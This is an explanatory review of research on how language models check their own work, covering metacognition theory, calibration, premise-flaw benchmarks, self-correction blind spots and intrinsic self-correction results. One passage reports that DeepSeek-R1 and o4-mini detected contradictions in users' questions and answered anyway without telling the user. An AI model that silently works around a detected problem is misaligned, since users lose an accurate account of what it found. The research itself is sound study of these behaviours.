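# Spontaneous and prompted self-monitoring in language models, compared with human metacognition

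## What is self-monitoring, and when is it spontaneous?

Self-monitoring means keeping track of one's own work, such as by noticing that a step looks wrong, that an answer is shaky, or that a question is beyond one's knowledge. In people, it is part of metacognition, the psychological term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the term "metacognition" loosely to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Some papers use the term for any revision of an output, while others use it for a judgment that draws on a model's internal state.

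Using the term "self-monitoring" loosely makes it harder to understand why a model will often find an error when told to look, but let the same error pass otherwise. Explaining this failure requires distinguishing the checking itself from what triggered it.

### One slip, caught three ways

Suppose we ask a model how many pencils remain after a school buys 16 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 150. The model writes that 16 × 24 = 364, then that 364 − 150 = 214, and answers 214. The subtraction is correct, but 16 × 24 is 384, so 234 pencils remain.

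Suppose the model writes 364, continues with "Wait, 16 × 20 is 320 and 16 × 4 is 64, so that should be 384", and finishes with 234. This is spontaneous monitoring, which is checking that starts during a task without any request or cue.

In concurrent prompted monitoring, the instructions tell the model to rate every step as it writes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, required the model to give two percentages after each step, one for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was on track. A model that writes 364 and then rates the step at 30% has registered a possible problem, but it did so at a point where the instructions required a rating.

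In after-the-fact prompted monitoring, the request comes once the solution is finished, such as a question about whether 214 is correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied this with trivia questions in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They had a model answer a question, gave it back its own answer with an instruction to judge it (Y or N), and then had it answer again.

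A model asked to rate its steps as it goes must also solve the problem, and it hasn't yet written the later steps that might expose a mistake. When it is asked afterward whether its work is right, it has the whole text and only has to judge it. The question is also a slight hint, since people rarely ask whether something is right unless it might be wrong.

Some cases are harder to classify. In a technique called budget forcing, software appends a word such as "Wait" when a model stops too early, and the model continues from there. The resulting text can look exactly like a spontaneous check, but the check is prompted because the cue came from outside the model. A check is also prompted if it follows a standing instruction to double-check all arithmetic, even if that instruction came long before the slip. But when a model re-examines its work on an ordinary question, the check is spontaneous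 even if training rewarded the habit. This definition includes a model that writes "Wait" every few lines by rote, so a count of spontaneous checks is not very informative unless one also knows whether they fall on errors.

### How a model comes to read its own mistakes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sebastian Raschka's *autoregressive text generation* describes this loop, in which the model adds each token to its input before predicting the next. Once the model has written 364, it computes the subtraction from a text that contains 364. It can't erase the number, so it can only make a correction by writing more text.

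A language model's internal state at any point in a text depends only on the text up to that point. Kumaran and colleagues used this fact to study Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, on Gemma's state at the line break right after its answer, which the later request to verify could not have affected. Among wrong answers, the probe separated those Gemma would later flag from those it would endorse, with little overlap.

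Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that language models may not separately evaluate their own answers unless prompted to. Gemma had evidently done some evaluation before it was asked. That alone does not show that Gemma was checking its work, because it expressed the evaluation in a verdict only after it was asked for one.

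Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for running models, explains in *Templates for Chat Models* that a chat model still processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with no built-in handling of who said what. A chat template therefore wraps each message in markers that show whether it belongs to the user or to the assistant, which is the model's own role. Only these markers, wording and position distinguish the model's messages from the user's.

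Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes "prefilling", a feature that lets someone place text inside the assistant's reply for the model to continue. An experimenter can use it to plant the error "16 × 24 = 364" in the model's own solution, put the same line in a user's message, and compare how the model responds.

The kind of model also matters. An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow requests and normally writes its solution straight into the reply. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The chat template can make room for this reasoning. The Qwen-3 template, described in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, has a marked-off block for thinking at the start of the assistant's turn. Theron tested only instruction-tuned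 models, four of them with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, and points out that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 acquired a good deal of backtracking through reinforcement learning. We shouldn't assume that results for one kind of model apply to the other without testing them.

### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in *Metamemory* (1990) divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta level's model. In control, the meta level starts, continues or stops the object level's activity. They compared the two processes to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. The object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens returned to the framework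 in a 1994 chapter, "Why investigate metacognition?".

In the pencil problem, multiplying and subtracting are object-level work. Noticing that 364 looks wrong is monitoring. Redoing the multiplication, withholding the answer, and asking for a calculator are all forms of control.

Nelson and Narens argued that monitoring and control are logically independent, because controlling a system does not by itself provide information about it. They described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot control it, and a mechanism that controls a system but receives no feedback from it.

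In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) looked for these patterns in 20 language models by asking after each answer whether the model wanted to keep or withdraw it. Some models withdrew wrong answers much more often than right ones, as expected when monitoring and control work together. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Five models kept almost everything, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model that doesn't detect its errors would also keep its wrong answers.

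In a language model, one network writes both the solution and the doubts about it, so "object level" and "meta level" are best read as names for jobs, not for separate systems. There is a little evidence that the jobs draw on different parts of the network. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged a model's processing of a question and then restored it layer by layer, to see which layers brought back its judgment of whether it could answer. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the judgment recovered most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the layers, while earlier work had placed the recall of facts at around one-third. Fu, Wu and colleagues caution that this separation in depth doesn't make the two independent.

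Most systems that have a model check its work let it generate first and verify later, skipping the step in which people assess a problem before committing to an approach. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) propose adding this step, but they offer no experimental evidence that it helps.

Nelson and Narens treated introspection as an imperfect instrument rather than a direct view of the mind. They compared it to a telescope used by someone who studies telescopes, and who wants to know both what the instrument gets right and how it distorts. This approach also works well for language models. A model's statement that it is 95% sure should be treated as an output and compared with how often the model is right when it says this.

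### Judgments before and after the answer

Researchers mostly collect two kinds of self-monitoring judgments. A feeling of knowing is a judgment before answering of whether one will be able to answer. Retrospective confidence is a judgment after answering of how likely the answer is to be right.

In psychology the first term is narrower. Nelson and Narens use it mainly for items that a person can't recall at the moment, where the judgment is about whether the person nonetheless knows the item or will remember it on a later test. They also allow for a very fast version that precedes any attempt at recall, as when a game-show contestant hits the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. The machine-learning usage resembles the buzzer. Fu and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly and compute

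J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where the P's are the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. A J near 1 amounts to "I can answer this", and a J near 0 to "I can't".

The timing of a confidence judgment changes what it can be based on. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) suggests that confidence reported before answering reflects whether the model knows the answer, while confidence reported afterwards may reflect whether the model can verify an answer already written. Similarly, a person who cannot name the capital of Australia may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong.

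The distinction is less clear if the model reasons before judging. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked it at successive points whether it could solve the problem. Its judgments became more decided as the solution grew longer. The study compared these judgments with the model's own final yes or no, not with whether it got the problem right, so the result doesn't show that they became more accurate.

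Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, call confidence after an answer a "judgment of learning", citing Nelson and Narens. But Nelson and Narens use the term for a prediction of future test performance on something one can recall now, such as a student's estimate of whether they will still remember today's vocabulary on Friday. Cao and colleagues measure retrospective confidence. The label matters because these judgments aren't interchangeable. Nelson and Narens report that people's judgments of learning and feelings of knowing are not highly correlated, so a finding about one is poor evidence about the other.

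Researchers measure both feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence by asking questions. A model could score perfectly on both measures and still never stop to question its own work without being asked.

### Four links from error to repair

For an error to end in a correction without outside help, four things have to happen:

1. An error signal exists: something in the model's internal state differs because the step is wrong.
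2. The model reads the signal out, so that it affects a rating, a word of doubt or some other output.
3. The read-out triggers a check.
4. The repair succeeds.

If any one of these fails, the pencil problem still ends in 214. There may have been no signal inside the model that 364 was wrong, or there may have been one that never reached the text. The model may also have rated its confidence in the step at 30% and subtracted anyway, or redone the multiplication and got 364 again. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell which of these happened. Even the full text doesn't show whether a signal was missing or was present but never expressed.

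There is evidence that the links can fail separately.

- *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) slipped errors into the material that five models were reasoning over. A probe detected the errors almost perfectly while the models' stated confidence did not, which points to a break at the read-out. (These were planted errors, though, and a model's own slips may leave a fainter trace.)
- Cao and colleagues found that confidence predicted correctness in the models they tested, yet the models did not reliably adjust their reasoning effort to match it.
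- *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a probe to flag suspicious steps and then told the model to redo them. At most 11.8% of the model's errors came out corrected, so a check can start in the right place and still fail at the repair.

Most experiments on self-checking supply one or more links from outside. Requiring a rating forces some kind of read-out, and an instruction to check replaces the trigger. Theron went further and overwrote the ratings. The four models' own ratings had averaged 95% or more at the steps where they made their first error. When Theron replaced those ratings with 10%, the models corrected themselves more often. The inserted low ratings substituted for the missing read-out, and the later links then worked at least some of the time.

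This suggests that if a model misses a slip while working but finds and fixes it on request, it can repair the slip and the failure lies earlier, perhaps only in what triggers the check. Developmental psychologists call the corresponding pattern in children a production deficiency: a child may have a strategy but use it only when told to. However, a request to check makes the model process its text again under a new instruction, which may create an error signal that wasn't there before. Success on request therefore shows only that the model can produce the signal. To find out whether the signal was already there, researchers have to examine the model's internals at a point before the request, as in the experiment on Gemma.

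### Scoring a check

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer, and a simple rule flags every answer below 70% for review.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Actually | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | right | left alone |
| 2 | 80% | right | left alone |
| 3 | 80% | right | left alone |
| 4 | 80% | right | left alone |
| 5 | 80% | wrong | missed error |
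| 6 | 60% | right | false alarm |
| 7 | 60% | right | false alarm |
| 8 | 60% | right | false alarm |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | caught error |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | caught error |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. It is perfect here because four of the five answers given at 80% confidence are right, as are three of the five given at 60%.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones; psychologists often call it sensitivity or resolution. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, ties in 10 and has lower confidence in 3, AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21,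 or about 0.62. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, while a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be bad at picking out its own errors. For example, a model that rates every answer 70% and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Adding 15 points to every rating in the table would make the model overconfident, but its AUROC would stay at 0.62 because the order of its answers wouldn't change. Steyvers and Peters give the real example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was overconfident on multiple-choice questions but still reached an AUROC of 0.78. Discrimination matters more for deciding which step to recheck, because moving the threshold can correct uniform overconfidence but can't help if right and wrong answers get the same ratings.

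Discrimination is also distinct from task accuracy. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the feeling of knowing became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 points while AUROC fell from 0.74 to about 0.52, which is close to guessing.

A false alarm is a check that flags something correct as wrong. The rule in the table catches two of the three errors but also raises false alarms on three of the seven right answers. If the model rechecks those three and confirms them, it only wastes some computation, but if it abandons them, the check may do more harm than good. When Theron inserted doubt after correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by as much as 22.8 points.

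Kumaran and colleagues use "false alarm" to mean a wrong answer that the model accepts, whereas here it means a right answer that the model rejects. Even when asked directly, Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, so it had many false alarms by their definition. It had very few by the definition used here, because it also accepted 98% of its right answers.

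## How much more do models catch when told to look?

How much an instruction to look for errors helps depends partly on where the error is. The model has to challenge the user if the error is a false or contradictory claim in their question, and has to retract something it has just written if the error is in its own solution. Flawed questions are easier to study because an experimenter can give a model the same question with and without the instruction.

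### Flaws in the question

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Premise Critique Bench, built from 1,200 mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Each problem has an original version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with the added instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering" and a request to report any errors.

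Some of the flaws are plain contradictions, such as a problem stating that Timothy has three times as many pens as George and then that he has twice as many. In other cases, the user presents a worked solution with a mistake and asks about something else. One solution uses 60% of an 80-foot tree where the problem gives 80%, and the user asks only why the last step multiplies by $1.20. DeepSeek-V3 explained the multiplication and repeated the wrong total.

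Li and colleagues gave a model credit only if its answer pointed out the actual flaw. The 15 models they tested did this for 26% of the flawed problems on average without the instruction, and for 66% with it. Eight of the models give an idea of the range:

| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 39.7 |
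| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 45.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2% | 53.5% | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 46.4 |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 70.2 |

With the instruction, even the lowest-scoring of the 15 models, Llama 4 Maverick, had a higher rate than any model had without it. How well a model finds flaws on request is a poor guide to how often it reports them unasked. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked last without the instruction and second with it. Larger size helped mainly when models were told to look. Among the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, going from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the prompted rate by 10 points and the unprompted rate by 4.

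Without prompting, the models did best on direct contradictions, of which DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55%. They did worst when the user gave them a partial solution containing a mistake and asked them to finish it. Rates were also lower on harder mathematics, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from about 48% on the grade-school problems to 29% on the hardest.

A low unprompted rate doesn't always mean that the model missed the flaw. In one partial solution, the user calculates 20% of $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 recalculated it as $15 and reached the right total, but never mentioned the error. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, which is fair if the aim is to tell users about their mistakes. But such a failure is weak evidence that the model would carry the mistake into its own answer.

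This problem is bigger with reasoning models. One flawed question gives the amount of yarn Mariah used both as a quarter of a 364-yard skein, which is 91 yards, and as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the contradiction in its reasoning, decided that the fraction was probably a distractor, and gave an answer based on 182 yards without telling the user about it. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in o4-mini and suggest this may explain why both o4-mini and o3-mini scored so low unprompted. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring worked in these cases but control failed, because the model answered when it should have reported the problem.

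Response lengths are consistent with this. On the easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for a sound problem and 2,590 for a flawed one. When told to check, it wrote only 1,014 for a flawed one. Apparently R1 was already spending a lot of effort on the flaws, and the instruction let it report them and stop. So some of the gap in reasoning models comes from flaws they detect but don't report. It is hard to say how much, because Li and colleagues give examples of unreported detection but not a count.

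Newer models still miss many flaws. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book in print larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the flaw most often, in 60.0% of cases, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5.5 and 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average was 51.5%, pulled down by two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 that noticed only about a fifth of the flaws. The other nine models noticed between 54% and 60%.

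Once a model had detected a flaw, it could usually identify the cause. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.92 out of 1 on this. But Chen and colleagues never told the models to look for flaws, so their results show that unprompted detection is still low but not how much prompting would improve it.

### Better detection or more complaints?

Li and colleagues added their instruction only to flawed problems, so they didn't measure how often it would make a model object to sound ones. This matters because a model can catch more errors just by objecting to more problems.

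*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested a Llama model on both sound questions and questions with false assumptions. Without an instruction to check, the model never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When told to check, it challenged 74% of the false assumptions, but it also objected to 57% of the sound questions, for example by insisting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. At these rates, if half of all questions were flawed, only 56% of its objections would be to flawed ones. Even when it explicitly challenged a false assumption, its challenge matched the known correction only about half the time.

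Qwen2.5-7B did worse still, objecting to 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction mostly made these models object more readily, whether or not the question was flawed. This is like raising the cut-off from 70% to 90% in the earlier example of ten answers, where the rule then catches every error because it flags every answer.

More capable models seem to do better than this. In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on questions with factual errors, faulty logic, missing information, or bad spelling and grammar. In the unprompted condition, the models saw only the question. In the prompted condition, which the paper labels "chain-of-thought", they were also told to check the question for mistakes first.

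Zeng and colleagues mixed in an equal number of sound questions and scored the models by F1, which combines two things: the share of flawed questions that the model flags (recall) and the share of its flags that fall on flawed questions (precision). The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The instruction raised the average F1 for detection from 47 to 75 out of 100, and every model improved. GPT-4o went from 43.5 to 82.2 and Claude 3.5 from 64.0 to 83.2. A model that objected to every question would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of about 67. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored well above this with the instruction, so they were telling flawed questions from sound ones. DeepSeek-V2 made a large gain, from 29.4 to 62.9, but still scored lower than a model that objected to everything.

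The exact size of these gains is uncertain. The sound questions came from a trivia collection, whereas GPT-4o wrote the flawed ones, often by adapting other datasets, so a model might partly be responding to differences in style. Some of the "missed" errors are also errors a sensible assistant would ignore. GPT-4o's unprompted F1 was 73.0 on factual errors but only 6.5 on language errors, which included questions like "Whear can I find the histori of the renowns Renaissance art?" Most people who type this want to know about Renaissance art, so counting such cases as failures makes unprompted checking look worse than it is.

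Detecting a flaw on request is also easier than fixing it. When told to look for flaws, GPT-4o had an F1 of 60.8 for correcting them accurately, more than 20 points below its score for detecting them.

An example can work as well as an explicit request. When Zeng and colleagues showed GPT-4o one reply that pointed out a flaw, its detection score rose to 85.6, slightly higher than with the instruction. Training can make such cues unnecessary. After fine-tuning on examples of flawed questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 42.1 to 90.2 when the prompt contained only the question. That counts as spontaneous checking, but the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of flaws.

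The wording of a request also affects how much a model catches. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model judged written chains of reasoning, some of which left out a necessary premise. When the prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the model caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt based on a taxonomy of errors raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. Telling the model specifically to look for missing premises raised it to 90%, but also raised false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the model worse at spotting contradictions and made-up facts.

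There is therefore no single prompted rate to compare with the unprompted one. Li and colleagues used a fairly general instruction, and a more specific one might have widened the gap, though with more false alarms. Writing a more specific instruction also requires knowing roughly what is wrong, and someone who already knows that needs the check less.

### The same error in two places

A missed error is harder to interpret when it is in the model's own output, because the model might not have looked for it or might not have known enough to recognize it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or, through prefilling, in the model's own reply. For instance, when a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, the model replies that the answer is 2, but when its own reply already contains "The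 answer is 3", it ends its turn without correcting the error.

Tsui measures how often a model reaches the right final answer in each condition, and defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, meaning its success rate is 65% lower when the error is its own. A blind spot of 0 would mean it does equally well in both conditions, and a blind spot of 1 would mean it never corrects the error in its own reply.

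Across 14 open models that were not reasoning models, or that ran with their reasoning mode off, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui used three sets of errors, and the models' average accuracy on each was as follows:

| Planted error | In the user's message | In the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 91% | 50% |
| Mistakes inserted into grade-school solutions | 88% | 18% |
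| Mistakes from real model-written solutions to harder problems | 62% | 20% |

Models varied widely around the average, especially on the trivial questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the wrong answers in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B corrected less than 1%. The blind spot also appears outside mathematics. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and on keeping track of shuffled objects.

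Most closed models don't allow prefilling, but Tsui tested two from Anthropic that do. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they were in the user's message and 42.7% when they were in its own reply. A lack of knowledge can't explain that difference, or why appending "Wait" after the planted error removed most of the blind spot in the open models.

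The blind spot doesn't directly measure the gap between prompted and spontaneous checking, because neither condition includes a request to check. An answer in the user's message does invite the model to respond to it, though, which makes it a weak prompt. The error's position also matters, and it differs between the conditions. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while an error in the model's reply comes in the middle or at the end of it. With the trivial questions, the planted sentence already completes the answer, so it is natural for a model to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the speaker and the position independently.

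*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers some evidence that the apparent author of a claim itself affects whether models flag it. Models flagged the same claim more often when it appeared to come from someone else. Changing the apparent author helped more than telling models to distrust themselves or repeating the claim within their own reasoning. The experiments had only 30 cases per setting, so they support the direction of the effect better than its size.

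### Recovery without a request

Another study with planted errors appears to contradict Tsui's conclusion. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then altered a detail, such as a decimal point or an arithmetic operation, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The prompt included no instruction to check for errors.

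All seven models recovered at least some of the time. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal pay for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. The solution gave an overtime rate of $15 an hour before Llama 3.3 70B noted that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. In other recoveries, the model used the right number from then on without commenting on the wrong one.

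Still, the alterations did a great deal of damage. These are the shares of grade-school problems that the models solved:

| Model | Unaltered | After the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

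Leaving out R1, the average loss was 61.6 points. Silver and colleagues emphasise that models without special training in self-correction recover at all, whereas Tsui emphasises how much better they do when the error is in the user's message. The numbers are compatible. Llama 3.3 70B lost 55% of its usual success in Silver and colleagues' experiment and had a blind spot of 69% on Tsui's grade-school problems. The baselines differ, so the two figures needn't match, but in both experiments the model sometimes corrected a planted error unasked and more often didn't.

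Silver and colleagues also tested whether it matters who wrote the text before the error, by having the models continue altered solutions that began with another model's writing. This made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B (46.4% against 43.1%), but QwQ fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. QwQ's tendency to re-examine its work seems to depend on the text being in its usual style. Experiments that insert foreign text into a model's reply could therefore underestimate how well some reasoning models check their own writing, though the other models in the study showed no comparable drop.

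### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error also might be one the model would never have made, and Silver and colleagues concede that this may make recovery artificially easy. A model that normally multiplies correctly has a good chance of noticing a wrong product that someone else inserted, but when it gets the product wrong itself, whatever caused the mistake may still be present when it checks.

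Tsui tested this by collecting errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presenting each model's errors back to it in the user's message. The models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 90% of the mistakes planted in solutions to grade-school problems when they were in the user's message, but only 6% of its own mistakes in a separate set of mathematics problems. Part of the gap is due to olympiad problems in the separate set, but without the hardest problems the figure still rises only to 12.5%. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the planted mistakes and 10% of its own, or 12% without the hardest problems.

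Tsui calls these figures a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. If a model corrects its own error when the error appears in a user's message, it evidently could have done so before. If it doesn't, it may lack the knowledge, or it may again have failed to check, since the user still hasn't asked it to. Models might catch more errors when asked directly, as Gemma did when it rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers, although Gemma is a larger model and the task was different.

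These real errors also can't show how often models correct themselves spontaneously, because Tsui kept only errors that the models had left uncorrected.

The 64.5% blind spot is good evidence that models often fail to use knowledge they have, but it doesn't estimate how many everyday errors they would fix if they checked. When Tsui tested small models on their own mistakes, moving the mistakes into the user's message got at most about one in ten of them corrected, or one in eight on the easier mathematics problems. If many of the remaining mistakes reflect missing knowledge, a reminder to check won't fix those.

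## Does asking a model to check its own answer improve it?

Catching more errors on request improves a model's accuracy only if the model also repairs those errors and leaves its correct work alone. Researchers usually test this with intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. They compare accuracy before and after the revision.

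### Early gains and their causes

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, write feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using the feedback, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. The largest gains came on tasks with no single right answer. For example, judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first drafts about 75% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, however, none of the three main models gained more than 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics rose above 5 points only when the model received an outside signal that its answer was wrong.

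Other early studies did report large gains on reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to an answer key. The software checked each answer against the key and stopped revising once the answer was right, so the model could never lose a right answer. With the key, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on 200 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Without it, GPT-4 fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% without it.

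*Self-Refine* had a different problem. In one task, a model had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, but the instructions for the first draft were less informative than those for the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Reviewing an answer also takes computation that could be used to generate new answers. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems, which gave 83.0% accuracy after nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

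### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction involves detecting an error, locating it, and repairing it. In the pencil problem, a model detects the error if it judges that 214 is wrong, locates it if it points to the step 16 × 24 = 364, and repairs it if it reaches 234.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested locating and repairing mistakes separately. They built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in one task where a program did it. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes weren't subtle. Yet GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none,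 only 52.9% of the time.

Asking models about each step separately tended to catch more errors, but it also made them flag more flawless solutions. This is expected, because each extra judgment is another chance to flag a correct step by mistake. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

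Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could fix a wrong answer when the true location of the mistake was known. Their software cut the solution off just before the wrong step, had PaLM 2 generate up to eight replacements for that step, chose one that differed from the original, and let PaLM 2 finish from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Cutting the solution off at a random place fixed 5% to 22%.

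Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Their results support this but don't show that PaLM 2 was good at repair. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the mistake's location was supplied, and PaLM 2 never had to work out what the mistake was, because the software had already removed it.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They found no convincing case in which prompting alone had enabled a model to correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for instance, it can check each name separately. Models also did well when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running their code, or when they had been extensively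 trained to correct themselves.

Newer models are much better at locating mistakes. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reran BIG-Bench Mistake on several of them. These are the shares of solutions for which each model gave the right location:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
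| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets in order | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |

The table makes the progress since GPT-4 look somewhat larger than it was, because GPT-4 had already reached 68% on logical deduction when it judged one step at a time. Training in long reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement either. Qwen3-30B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, did about as well on arithmetic and shuffled objects as Qwen3-30B Thinking, which is.

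All of these models were judging PaLM 2's work, so given the blind spot that Tsui found, their scores may overstate how well they would locate their own mistakes.

### Correcting errors without detecting them

A model can also correct an error even if it doesn't recognise the error when asked whether its answer is correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collected their wrong solutions. Li asked each model in one request whether its solution was correct, and in another to check each step and correct any errors.

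| Model | Wrong solutions | Judged wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 solutions, at least 28 of which it had failed to reject in the other request. This is probably because a request to correct a solution lets the model solve the problem again, so it can reach the right answer without judging the first one wrong.

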